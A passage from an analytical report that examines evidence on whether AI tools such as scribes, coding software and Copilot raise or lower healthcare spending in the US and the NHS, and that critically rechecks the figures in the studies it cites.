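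Most of that period came before scribes were common, and the billing rules changed partway through. There was also no comparison group, though Trilliant's earlier research provides a rough one. Across American physicians' offices, the share of visits billed with the level 4 code for established patients rose by 6.5 percentage points between 2018 and 2023. Much of the rise at the six systems would probably have happened without scribes.

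Trilliant considers fraud an unlikely explanation because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. This reasoning seems too quick, because vendors that compete on revenue can each tune their software towards higher codes without conspiring. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, allows for something like this when she says in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that the tools may be "pushing the envelope a little bit," depending on how they're tuned.

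The Peterson Health Technology Institute describes a health system that gained far more than those in the scribe studies above. After it introduced a scribe, level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7% and level 5 visits by 5%. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month, six times the $167 that Rotenstein and colleagues estimated. The numbers come from a report about customers of Suki, which makes the scribe, so they have the usual weaknesses of a vendor case study.

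The figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Suppose a doctor sees 200 established patients a month, 100 of them at level 4 and 20 at level 5. Increases of 7% and 5% would add eight higher-level visits, worth roughly $320 at $40 each. If the report meant percentage *points*, the increase would be 24 visits, which could produce about $1,000. The reported revenue may also include income from extra visits.

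*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) had a better design. A network of six hospitals gave its doctors the Abridge scribe at different times, without telling them the exact date in advance, so doctors still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Doctors with access billed about 20% more RVUs a month, compared with 5.8% in the UCSF study. They had five or six more visits a month and about three more visits billed at level 4 or 5.

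Aslim and colleagues conclude that the complex visits reflect care that doctors actually delivered, because the scribe captures each visit more completely. That doesn't follow, since a more complete note would raise the codes even if the care stayed the same. Their numbers are better evidence for the conclusion. Three complex visits out of five or six extra ones is a normal proportion for a large health system (at the six systems Trilliant examined, it was 53% to 73% in 2024). The doctors may mostly have seen more patients and billed for them in the usual way, though payers would still spend more.

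Investors, insurers and providers all seem to accept in private that AI scribes raise coding intensity. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson institute says they told her it was "quite clear" (Advisory Board, 2026), but she also told Axios that there was not yet good data for 2025 to back this up.

In a University of Minnesota study, Neprash and her colleague Paige Nong are using national Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted scribes, according to McDill (2026). They plan to separate the spending caused by extra visits from the spending caused by higher codes, which earlier studies could do only for single health systems. The university scheduled the study to finish in December 2026. Because the study uses only claims, it can't show whether the higher codes are justified.

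### The Blue Cross analyses

The most prominent dollar figures for AI coding come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member insurers cover more than 100 million people. Insurers pay the bills and want to pay less, so they have an interest in high estimates.

In March 2026 the association's data partner published *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of hospital admissions from April 2022 to March 2025. It measured the share of admissions that hospitals billed as complex, meaning that the patient had a complication or a second significant condition. The share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the rest.

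Wennberg and colleagues take this gap as a sign that something unusual happened at the fast-growing hospitals. But they picked those hospitals because their coding had grown fastest, so some gap was inevitable. These hospitals also started below the others, so part of their growth may have been catching up. Catching up can't explain all of it, because they finished well above the others.

The evidence on anaemia after childbirth is more specific. Heavy bleeding can leave a new mother with too few red blood cells, and in serious cases she needs a transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues compared the two rates:

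| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia diagnosis, hospitals where it grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia diagnosis, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusions at the fast-growing hospitals rose by half while diagnoses tripled, although the paper describes transfusion rates as flat. The gap is striking, but it doesn't rule out a change in the patients.

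A presentation by a doctor at Blue Cross's Tennessee insurer, Sobel (2026), has a similar problem. One slide reads "More diagnoses, fewer treatments". Anaemia diagnoses rose from 4.6% to 7.1% of maternity admissions, while the proportion of diagnosed women who had transfusions fell from 8% to 6.5%. Multiplying the two rates shows that transfusions among diagnosed women actually rose, from 3.7 to 4.6 per 1,000 maternity admissions.

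Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) objects to using transfusions as a test. He says in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors often treat this anaemia with iron or monitor it, so a patient can have the condition without needing a transfusion. That is a good reason not to call the diagnoses false, but it does less to justify the higher bill, because the higher tier exists to cover the extra care that complicated patients need.

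One insurer's audit checked the diagnoses themselves at a single hospital system, where the share of maternity admissions with the anaemia code rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. The reviewers found that fewer than 20% of the cases they examined met clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of overbilling in the analysis, but the insurer chose the system because it was an extreme outlier, so the result can't be applied to other hospitals.

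In September the association published new figures, which Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reported for Reuters. This time the main examples came from major bowel surgery. Diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. The various totals are easy to mix up:

| Estimated added spending | What it covers | Period |
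|---|---|---|
| $22 million | The anaemia code in maternity admissions | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| $663 million | Hospital admissions nationwide | Same |
| At least $1.67 billion | Outpatient care nationwide | Same |
| $942 million | Admissions paid for by Blue Cross insurers | 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 |
| $653 million | The part of the $942 million due to secondary diagnoses | Same |

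The $2.3 billion that newspapers quoted in March is the sum of the $663 million and the $1.67 billion. It comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*. September's total is lower mainly because it leaves out outpatient care, so the drop doesn't mean the problem shrank. The two totals cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

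Another March figure is harder to reconcile with these. Wennberg and colleagues report that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and attribute about a fifth of this, or 1.8 percentage points, to coding. If admissions cost an insurer roughly $1,200 per member a year, coding added about $22 per member, or $1.3 billion for the 62 million members they studied. This is twice the $663 million estimated for the whole country over a longer period. The association may have attributed only part of the coding growth to AI in its dollar estimate.

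None of these figures is large compared with total spending. Spread over 100 million members, $942 million in two years is less than $5 per person per year.

### How the insurers linked the codes to AI

Insurance claims don't record whether software suggested a code, so Wennberg and colleagues inferred the role of AI from the timing, the concentration of growth in certain hospitals and diagnoses, and hospital press releases announcing new AI scribes. They also cited a survey in which a third of American hospitals reported using generative AI in 2024. In another survey, of 43 health systems, 60% were testing or using scribes and 45% were testing or using software that assigns codes by itself.

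The September analysis adds that some of the increasingly common diagnoses can be based on a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find. That explanation and the timing are both plausible, but the researchers didn't do the obvious test of comparing hospitals that had the software with hospitals that didn't.

Coding levels were also rising long before this software existed. Trilliant cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, compared with earlier coding practice. The estimate covers different patients and uses a different baseline, but it shows that hospitals could raise their codes substantially without generative AI.

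Luke Chalker, who leads data science at the association, told CNBC that "multiple factors" affect coding and that AI appears to be "playing a role," according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Reuters attributed nearly $1 billion in extra costs to AI tools in its headline, without mentioning other factors.

### Sicker patients or better records

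The American Hospital Association argues that patients really are sicker. The population is ageing, simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, and the case-mix index, a standard measure of how severe hospitals' cases are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. The first two points are reasonable, though ageing explains less among commercially insured patients, most of whom are under 65. The third is circular because analysts calculate the index from the billing groups that hospitals assign, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

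Billing companies reply that doctors left things out of their notes for years and that the software corrects this (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but some make no difference to the patient's care.

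The insurers and the billing companies could both be right, because more complete coding can raise payments even when every diagnosis is accurate. Insurers agreed to their prices when doctors recorded fewer conditions. Suppose an insurer pays $10,000 for a simple admission and $15,000 for a complex one, and hospitals code 30% of admissions as complex. The average payment is $11,500. If software finds real but previously unrecorded conditions and the complex share rises to 40%, the average becomes $12,000 for the same patients and care.

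The insurer could return to paying $11,500 per admission by cutting all its prices by about 4%. A hospital without the software would then receive about $11,020 per admission, $480 less than before, even though it had never gained from the higher codes. The Peterson institute notes that hospitals without the software tend to be smaller, more rural and independent.

Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, the agency that oversees Medicare, expects AI to raise healthcare costs in the short term but thinks the long-term savings will be worth it. He warned in September that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

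### Downcoding

Insurers have started to respond with their own software. A typical programme flags doctors who bill level 4 and 5 visits unusually often and pays some of those bills one level lower. The Advisory Board puts the average difference at $50. Dai and colleagues report that Cigna, a large insurer, began automatically reducing many such claims in October 2025 unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level.

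Downcoding saves the insurer money even when the original code was right, because appealing costs the clinic money. If an appeal costs $25 and would recover $50, it is worth filing only when the clinic has at least an even chance of winning. A clinic that expects to win 40% of these appeals is better off accepting every reduction, including the mistaken ones.

If AI software cuts the cost of an appeal to $5, the clinic should appeal whenever its chance of winning is better than one in ten. The insurer then has many more appeals to read and will want software to read them. Whaley calls this an "administrative arms race" and says the tools are expensive for both sides and have nothing to do with caring for patients.

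The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often downcode claims without reading the medical record, then reverse the decision on appeal. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn their downcoding programmes after such complaints, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict automated downcoding. According to the Peterson institute, nobody yet knows how much these programmes have changed the total cost of care.

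### Prior authorization

The Peterson institute cites estimates that prior authorization cuts medical and drug costs by as much as 5%. But each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, for a total of $60 to $80. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2024. At one round each, these would have cost insurers and providers $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion.

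Much of the work of getting insurance approval comes from differences between insurers' rules. Four large insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3% of those. Providers now use AI to fill in forms, justify treatment and write appeals, while insurers use it to sort requests and help reviewers decide.

Cheaper rounds lower the total only if their number doesn't grow too much. Suppose AI halves the cost of a round from $70 to $35, and a request that used to take one round now takes three:

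$$3 \times \$35 = \$105, \qquad \frac{\$105}{\$70} = 1.5.$$

The total rises by half, before anyone pays for the software. With two rounds the parties would break even.

The threefold increase is invented. Several participants in the institute's workshop described "bot wars," in which automated messages multiply, and one provider said that bots "don't get tired of asking questions," but the institute gives no count of the messages. It found no evidence so far that AI has lowered the average cost of these requests once the price of the software is included, but this does not show that the cost has risen.

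UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. These amounts cover far more than prior authorization. Each company is forecasting only its own costs, so if an insurer's software creates work for hospitals, or the reverse, the country saves less than the sum of the forecasts.

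AI's effect on how much treatment is approved could outweigh any savings on handling requests. Insurers initially refuse about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, providers appeal only 12% of refusals, and 82% of those appeals succeed. At these rates, insurers would refuse 100 of every 1,000 requests, and providers would appeal 12 of those refusals and win about 10. If AI cut the cost of appeals so much that providers contested every refusal, and only half succeeded because the new appeals were weaker, another 40 treatments would go ahead. At $2,000 each, they would cost $80,000, more than the $70,000 spent on handling all 1,000 requests. Spending would rise, although some of those patients should have received the care from the start.

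AI may do better where it prevents a dispute. Some insurers are testing systems that respond to approval requests while the patient is still with the doctor. If a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physical therapy and the guideline supports 12, the software can offer to approve 12 at once and list what is required to approve the rest. Optum, part of UnitedHealth, reported that a pilot for prescription drugs at the Cleveland Clinic cut appeals by 88% and refusals for missing information by 68%. These are the company's own figures. Disagreements about whether a patient needs an expensive treatment take longer and cost more to resolve than missing information.

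### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare has mostly paid claims without prior authorization. In January 2026 it began testing AI-assisted approval in six states under the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme. The programme covers a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, and private companies screen the requests.

It makes sense to require insurance approval for only a short list of expensive services. If a review costs the insurer and provider $70 and stops one request in ten, it saves an average of $500 per request for a $5,000 procedure but only $30 per request for a $300 scan, which is less than the review costs.

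The companies receive a share of the spending they avert, so they have a reason to refuse requests and to count every refusal as a saving. Auditors found this counting problem in Medicare's Fraud Prevention System. A refusal saves nothing if the doctor wins on appeal, and it saves less than the full price if the patient gets another treatment instead.

When the Peterson institute described WISeR in April, the programme had been running for about three months, too short a time to measure its net saving. To do that, Medicare would have to compare spending in states with and without WISeR, then subtract the companies' fees and the cost of the time doctors spend on requests.

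## The National Health Service: forecasts of staff time released

The British National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge and gets its money from taxes. If fee-for-service billing is the main reason AI hasn't lowered American health spending, savings should be easier to find in Britain.

The comparison is imperfect because the NHS also has some payment by activity. The UK government's *Impact statement* (2026), an official assessment of the current health plan for England, describes several payment methods. General practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) get most of their money as a fixed sum for each patient on their list, which is a form of capitation. Hospitals have long received a tariff for each planned treatment, while block contracts pay the same amount however many patients a service sees. The important difference from the United States is that ministers set the overall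 budget, about £205 billion for 2025–26. A hospital that bills for more can take a larger share of that budget, but its billing doesn't increase the total.

### Multiplying tasks by wages

British forecasts mostly start from staff time. The forecaster breaks jobs into tasks, estimates how much of the work AI could do, and multiplies the hours by what staff earn. UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government* describes a simple example. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, compared a local council's work with a database of 19,000 tasks and concluded that AI could automate or improve at least 26% of the council's tasks. It equated this to a million hours a year, which it valued at £30 million, or £30 an hour.

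The best-known NHS forecast of this kind came from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), another think tank, and Lord Darzi, a surgeon and former health minister. IPPR's *Embrace “full automation” to release “time to care” in the NHS* (2018) estimated that automation could free frontline staff time worth up to £12.5 billion a year, almost 10% of the NHS's running costs. It forecast another £6 billion in social care, where it estimated that technology could carry out 30% of tasks. If the £6 billion is 30% of the social care wage bill, that bill is £20 billion, and saving the full amount would require the technology to do all of those tasks without human help.

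IPPR wanted to release staff time for care, as its report's title indicates, so the staff would stay on the payroll. But Digital Health (2018) reported that the NHS could "shave off a tenth of its budget."

The Tony Blair Institute was clearer that saving money would require a smaller workforce. It estimated that AI could save about a fifth of public-sector working time. According to the institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, this could produce net savings of £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next, if the government chose to cut staff. Civil Service World's *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* reports that redundancy payments would cost about £24 billion, which suggests that many people would have to leave.

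The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce* also gives an estimate that assumes no job cuts among frontline staff such as nurses and care workers, who would instead work less unpaid overtime and provide better care. This reduces the time saved from a fifth to a sixth, which the institute values at £41 billion a year. The assumption matters a great deal for the NHS because so many of its staff are on the front line. Working less unpaid overtime would benefit nurses but wouldn't reduce the NHS's wage bill.

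The UK government also bases its forecasts on staff time saved. *Fit for the future* (2025), its ten-year health plan for England, says that saving 90 seconds per appointment would create capacity equal to more than 2,000 full-time GPs. This estimate is reasonable, since GPs in England hold roughly 165 million appointments a year, and 90 seconds each comes to about 4.1 million hours, or 2,500 GPs working 1,650 hours a year. But the plan would use this time for more appointments, so spending on GPs' pay would not fall.

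The plan also says digitisation will deliver more "for far lower cost." The impact statement, published six months later, is more cautious. It says a full costing is "not feasible," that technology can raise health spending, and that AI "could be" cost-saving in the long run.

### The Microsoft Copilot trial

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into office software such as Word, Outlook and Teams. More than 30,000 staff at 90 NHS organisations tried it. *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, a UK government press release from October 2025, reported an average saving of 43 minutes per person per day. It equated this to five weeks a year, which is right only if staff work 260 days a year and take no leave. At 220 days, the saving is just over four weeks.

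A more serious problem is that participants estimated their own savings, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025). Such estimates require people to guess how long a task would have taken without the software, and the guesses can be far off. Kaiser Permanente's early claim for its AI scribes also shrank greatly once later data came in.

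The press release also says that a full roll-out could save up to 400,000 hours a month. This figure seems to come mainly from counting meetings and emails:

- Copilot would save 83,333 hours of note-taking in a million online meetings, which is exactly five minutes per meeting.
- Summarising email chains would save 271,000 hours, or about 95 seconds for each of the 10.3 million emails sent.
- Another 13,200 hours would come from a source that the press release doesn't name.

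These add up to about 368,000 hours. The round five minutes looks more like an assumption than a measurement.

The two headline figures are also very hard to reconcile. If each user saves 43 minutes a day, or about 14 hours a month, then 28,000 users would save 400,000 hours a month. More people than that took part in the trial, and the NHS employs about 1.5 million.

NHS England, which runs the service, has since decided to give Copilot to 505,000 staff. Saving 43 minutes each a day would total 7.2 million hours a month, whereas a total of 400,000 hours a month would be little more than two minutes each a day. Both estimates are still in use. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* says the trial showed potential savings of "millions of hours" a month, while Microsoft says millions of hours a year.

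The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* values the deployment at roughly £120 million, or about £240 per person. If an hour of staff time costs £25, each user has to save just under ten hours to justify that price, or less than three minutes a day over one year. Copilot may well be worth buying, then, even if the 43-minute figure is a large exaggeration. But to get the £120 million back in cash within a year, the NHS would have to employ 3,000 fewer people at £40,000 each.

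### AI scribes in London

The main NHS evaluation of AI scribes, Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used observation as well as clinicians' own accounts. Observers sat in on 2,095 appointments with 104 clinicians at five London sites and timed what the clinicians did. Each clinician first worked as usual, then used a scribe made by the British company Tortus.

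The median appointment length fell from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes, matching the 90-second saving assumed in the government's plan. Averaged across clinicians, the reduction was 5.9% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 9.6%). Saving 90 seconds on each of 16 appointments adds up to 24 minutes, towards the top of the range in the American studies.

The study had no control group, and the clinicians had volunteered. The timings also left out work done after the patient had gone, so they could have missed time spent correcting the scribe's drafts, or time saved by clinicians who used to write their notes in the evening. In earlier phases of the project, the result depended heavily on the setting. The scribe shortened simulated consultations with actors by 26%, but it made no difference to the length of consultations in the first real clinics at Great Ormond Street.

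The largest claims come from the emergency department at St George's Hospital, where 24 clinicians used the scribe. Time spent on documentation fell from 12 minutes per patient to about six, and the number of patients each clinician saw per shift rose from 9.1 to 10.4. The York Health Economics Consortium, a research consultancy, then estimated what would happen if all 11,055 emergency doctors in England did as well. It assumed that doctors could use 80% of the saved time to see patients, which gave about 0.84 extra patients per shift. At an average cost of £323 per attendance, that is worth £271:

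$$£271 \times 220 \text{ shifts} \times 11{,}055 \text{ doctors} \approx £659 \text{ million a year}.$$

The consortium separately valued the time saved on documentation at £176 million. Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* reported the sum, £834 million a year, as money that a national roll-out could "unlock."

The sum counts most of the time twice, as minutes doctors no longer spend on notes and as the patients they see in those same minutes. The £659 million isn't a reduction in spending. Extra patients need nurses, blood tests and scans. If those cost £100 per patient, two million extra attendances would add £200 million to the NHS's costs. The estimate also doesn't subtract the price of the software.

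Emergency departments can't choose how many people arrive, so faster doctors would probably shorten waits more than they would increase attendances. The claim of 9,259 extra attendances a day also depends on every doctor working every day. With 220 shifts a year, the average is about 5,600. The consortium warns that its data come from one hospital and a few clinicians, and that doctors may not be able to use that much of the saved time for patients.

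The London Ambulance Service's results show why that warning matters. Crews using the scribe spent three minutes less at the scene with patients they took to hospital, but saw 0.7% fewer patients per shift. In the service's telephone hub, clinicians with the scribe assessed 2.3 patients an hour, compared with 2.0 for those without it. Both groups of users were very small, and the hub's users may have been faster anyway. Still, the difference between the hub and the crews makes sense if another caller is usually waiting, whereas a crew has to wait until someone needs an ambulance.

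### X-rays and CT scans

The official evidence on imaging AI is thinner. The UK government's impact statement says that half of English hospitals are piloting AI for CT scans and that it is "very likely" to reduce reporting time. Its source is a 2019 news item from a hospital trust in Lincolnshire. The statement also says that using AI in all NHS services could deliver an extra 555,000 X-ray reports and 80,000 CT reports a year. This is an estimate informed by clinicians who had piloted the technology, not a measured result.

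The extra reports would help patients waiting for a diagnosis, but they would cover less than 3% of the roughly 20 million X-rays and a little over 1% of the roughly 7 million CT scans that the English NHS carries out each year.

Reading scans is, however, one of the more likely sources of cash savings, because many hospitals pay outside companies to report scans their own staff don't have time to read. If these companies charged £5 per X-ray and £50 per CT scan, and the extra capacity replaced all of their work, the NHS would save about £6.8 million a year before the cost of the software.

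The impact statement also reports that diagnostic activity has risen by about 26% while the workforce has grown by about 8%. Activity per worker has therefore risen by about 17%, partly because of diagnostic technology, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of newer scanners or other changes.

### From freed hours to a smaller budget

In a tax-funded hospital, saved time is cash-releasing only if the hospital pays for fewer hours. Suppose that software frees 1,000 hours of nurses' time a month. The prices here are invented:

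| What happens to the 1,000 hours | Change in the hospital's monthly spending |
|---|---|
| Nurses go home on time instead of working unpaid | £0 |
| Nurses see 500 more patients, who each need £40 of tests and supplies | +£20,000 |
| The hospital leaves seven posts unfilled, at £3,500 a month each | −£24,500 |
| The hospital books 1,000 fewer hours from an agency, at £45 an hour | −£45,000 |

Cutting agency work saves the most because agencies charge more per hour and the hospital needs little notice to stop booking them. But the freed time has to come in usable blocks. Ten minutes from each of 40 nurses on a Tuesday afternoon doesn't replace an agency nurse on Saturday night. Managers also need to know where time is being freed. UCLPartners' *Implication of AI on the NHS Workforce* (2026) found that frontline teams in London are often adopting AI on their own, which makes it harder to plan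 staffing around it.

GP practices are different because many are independent partnerships that receive most of their income per patient. If a scribe lets a practice hire fewer temporary doctors, the partners can keep the saving. The NHS pays the same until it changes the contract, as an American payer does under capitation.

Treating more patients can still be a gain. The impact statement puts the cost of training one GP at £504,000, including living expenses and the trainee's salary, so training the 2,000 GPs in the government's forecast would cost about £1 billion. Getting the same capacity from software would be a bargain, even if it didn't reduce the budget. Some gains don't appear in any budget. In a trial of an AI triage tool at a GP practice in Sussex, the number of people waiting to speak to someone by phone fell by 29%, according to Global Government Forum's *UK National Health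 Service to use AI for faster care delivery*.

It is harder to tell whether patients end up healthier. LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026) describes research arguing that health systems measure time saved and appointments added, but usually not the effect on patients' health. In the London scribe evaluation, patients were about equally satisfied with and without the software.

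If AI is already helping the NHS treat more patients with the same staff, it should eventually raise productivity, which compares the care delivered with the resources used. Productivity in acute hospitals rose by 2.7% between April 2024 and March 2025, and the UK government's Copilot press release calls better use of technology and AI "a key part" of this. The Copilot trial can't have contributed much, because its participants were about 2% of NHS staff and the 43 minutes they reported saving is less than 10% of a working day. Even if the trial had lasted all year and every reported minute had gone into treating patients, it would have raised productivity by only about 0.2%. Productivity was still about 8% below its pre-pandemic level, so much of the rise may have been recovery.

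The plan would lower spending most directly through hiring. It says the NHS will have fewer staff in 2035 than a 2023 workforce plan projected. This would save money compared with that projection, even if the workforce keeps growing. But the NHS has to decide how many doctors and nurses to train years before it knows how much time AI will free. If it trains fewer and AI doesn't free the expected time, it will have to pay agencies to fill the gaps or let patients wait longer.

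## Why efficiency gains have rarely lowered total spending

The simplest explanation for the missing savings is that American providers earn more by providing more care. That can't be the whole explanation, because NHS hospitals also tend to use freed time to treat more patients. Economists have proposed several other explanations, each of which fits some technologies much better than others.

### Filling freed time with billable work

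*Opportunities for Technology-Enabled Care* (Anderson, Couture and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the US health department, reports that AI can free up to 25% of a clinician's workload, and that clinicians often spend this time on billable services. It cites estimates that each AI user has 20–29% more patient encounters, worth $58,000 to $84,000 a year. Those estimates look far too high, at least for AI scribes, because the large *JAMA* study found an increase of half a visit per week and about $2,000 a year.

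The brief has better evidence on remote monitoring, in which patients take readings at home and doctors bill for reviewing them. Practices that adopted it increased their Medicare revenue by 20% relative to matched practices that didn't. Practices that were already growing may have been more likely to adopt it, but 20% is a big difference.

Fee-for-service payment could also explain why computer-aided detection spread after Medicare started paying for it, even though it did little for patients. It doesn't explain joint replacement well. Surgeons learned to replace hips and knees through smaller incisions, so more patients could go home the same day, and Medicare began paying for outpatient joint replacements in the late 2010s. By 2024, more than three-quarters of these operations were outpatient, according to Cutler and Klarnet, who estimate that Medicare pays about 40% less for an outpatient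 procedure than for an inpatient one.

Hospitals accepted the lower price because their costs fell even more. In a hypothetical example, if Medicare pays $15,000 for an inpatient operation that costs the hospital $14,000, the hospital makes $1,000. If Medicare pays $9,000 for the outpatient version, which costs the hospital $7,000, the hospital makes $2,000 and Medicare saves $6,000. So fee-for-service can produce savings when the payer sets a lower price for the cheaper version of a service.

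Capitation, meanwhile, hasn't made providers rush to buy money-saving technology. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) discussed this with health systems, insurers and technology companies at a workshop in May 2026. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), the resulting July report, cites a survey of 276 organisations with accountable care contracts, which reward providers for keeping patients' total spending below a target. Only a third had adopted digital technology for a common chronic condition. (The survey was about opioid addiction and came out in 2023, so it is weak evidence about current AI.)

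One reason is that most providers contract with many payers. Suppose a visit costs a clinic $90 to deliver and earns $120 under fee-for-service. If software prevents the visit, the clinic saves $90 on a capitated patient but loses $30 on a fee-for-service patient. It gains overall only if more than a quarter of its patients are capitated. If $60 of the $90 is salaries and rent that the clinic has to pay anyway, the threshold rises to three-quarters.

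Caroline Pearson also blames a lack of evidence. In *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down* (Shryock, 2026), she says that providers under fee-for-service can buy technology to raise revenue, whereas providers responsible for total spending have to be confident that the technology will reduce that spending.

### Market power

When a provider's costs fall, competition should push its prices down. But a hospital with few rivals can keep its prices high, because insurers can't easily sell a plan that leaves it out. An insurer with few rivals can also keep its premiums high.

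From 1993 to 2000, American managed-care insurers made providers bid against each other for a place in their networks, and medical spending grew no faster than GDP. Growth picked up again after insurers loosened their restrictions. Cutler and Klarnet note that economists widely attribute the slowdown to the lower prices insurers negotiated, so payers can reduce spending without new technology. But many hospitals have got around tougher bargaining by buying doctors' practices and relabelling them as hospital outpatient departments, which get higher rates.

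The law limits how much of an efficiency gain insurers can keep. They must spend at least 85% of large employers' premiums on care, which leaves at most 15% for administration and profit. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in these premiums and spends exactly $850 million on care. If AI cuts its office costs by $20 million, the insurer can keep the $20 million as profit. If AI cuts its medical payments by $20 million instead, the insurer must refund that amount to customers. The rule protects customers, but it also gives insurers a stronger reason to automate their own paperwork than to use AI to make care cheaper.

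Market power explains much less about Medicare, which sets its prices by rule. Since 2012 Medicare has raised many of its prices by about 0.5 percentage points a year less than the rise in providers' input costs, to match productivity growth in the wider economy. By 2024 this had left those prices about 6% lower than they would otherwise have been, whether or not hospitals had become more productive. Medicare also cut the price of scans as they came to require less work. It could cut it again if AI drafts let radiologists read scans faster, but it would first need good data on how long readings take.

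### Demand for cheaper services

The common complaint that technology lowers costs everywhere except in healthcare makes most sense if "costs" means prices, as the health economist Michael Chernew points out in a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Technology and health care costs*. A lower price reduces total spending only if the quantity bought doesn't rise enough to offset it.

Suppose AI cuts the price of a scan from $200 to $150, and follow-up tests cost an average of $100 per scan:

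| Scans and price | Spending on scans | Spending including follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at $200 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 1,000 at $150 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| 1,200 at $150 | $180,000 | $300,000 |
| 1,400 at $150 | $210,000 | $350,000 |

Scan volume has to rise by a third to cancel the saving on the scans alone, but a rise of 20% is enough when the total includes follow-up tests.

Insured patients pay only part of the price, so their demand may depend more on waiting times and what doctors recommend. When doctors recommend more care than a fully informed patient would choose, economists call it induced demand. AI could add to it by finding more things to investigate. AJMC's *Experts Weigh Cost-Saving Promises of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a warning from the economist Hannah Neprash about software that rechecks old CT scans for unrelated problems, such as low bone mass. Some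 patients will benefit, but others will get more tests and worry without benefiting.

The history of imaging shows that this growth isn't inevitable. In the early 2000s, the number of images per 1,000 Medicare patients rose by about 80 a year. Growth slowed sharply around 2006–2008, even though prices were falling. Cutler and Klarnet suggest several reasons, including concern about radiation, higher charges to patients and prior authorization. They also think electronic records and better image storage reduced repeat scans, as RAND had predicted in 2005. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

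### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it always did. The players' pay still has to keep up with wages elsewhere, or they will find other jobs. So concerts become more expensive relative to goods that factories produce with less and less labour, and nursing does too, for the same reason.

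Labour makes up about 60% of hospitals' expenses, according to TechTarget's *The U.S. finally bent the healthcare cost curve, one economist says*. If wages rise 2% a year faster than inflation and staff treat no more patients, a hospital's cost per patient rises 1.2% a year. Software that cuts staff time per patient by 5% lowers costs by 3%, which two and a half years of wage growth would offset. Costs would be higher without the software, but the saving would be hard to see in a chart of national spending.

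This theory explains why spending can rise despite savings, but not why studies that compare similar providers find such small savings. Hospitals with electronic records pay much the same wages as hospitals without them, so wage growth should mostly cancel out in the comparison. The theory also doesn't explain why healthcare's share of the American economy rose only slightly, from 17.2% in 2010 to 18.0% in 2024.

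### New technology and the growth of spending

Health economists have long seen technology as the main cause of rising spending. In 1992, Joseph Newhouse estimated that ageing, wider insurance, higher incomes and similar causes together explained less than half of the growth, and he attributed most of the rest to new medical technology. The method is indirect, because the rest also includes the effects of anything he failed to measure.

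Burton Weisbrod had argued a year earlier that insurance affects which technologies companies develop. If insurers pay for whatever doctors order, a company can sell a slightly better treatment at a much higher price and has little reason to invent a cheaper one.

The effect on spending also depends on the type of treatment. *Technology Growth and Expenditure Growth in Health Care* (Chandra and Skinner, 2011) describes three types: highly effective treatments that doctors rarely overuse, such as HIV drugs; treatments that help only some patients, such as stents for blocked arteries; and treatments of uncertain value, such as intensive care for chronically ill people. Costs grow fastest in countries that give the second type to patients who don't benefit, or that provide a lot of the third. Automated eye screening for people with diabetes probably belongs to the first type, while the routine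 blood tests that language models suggest look more like the third.

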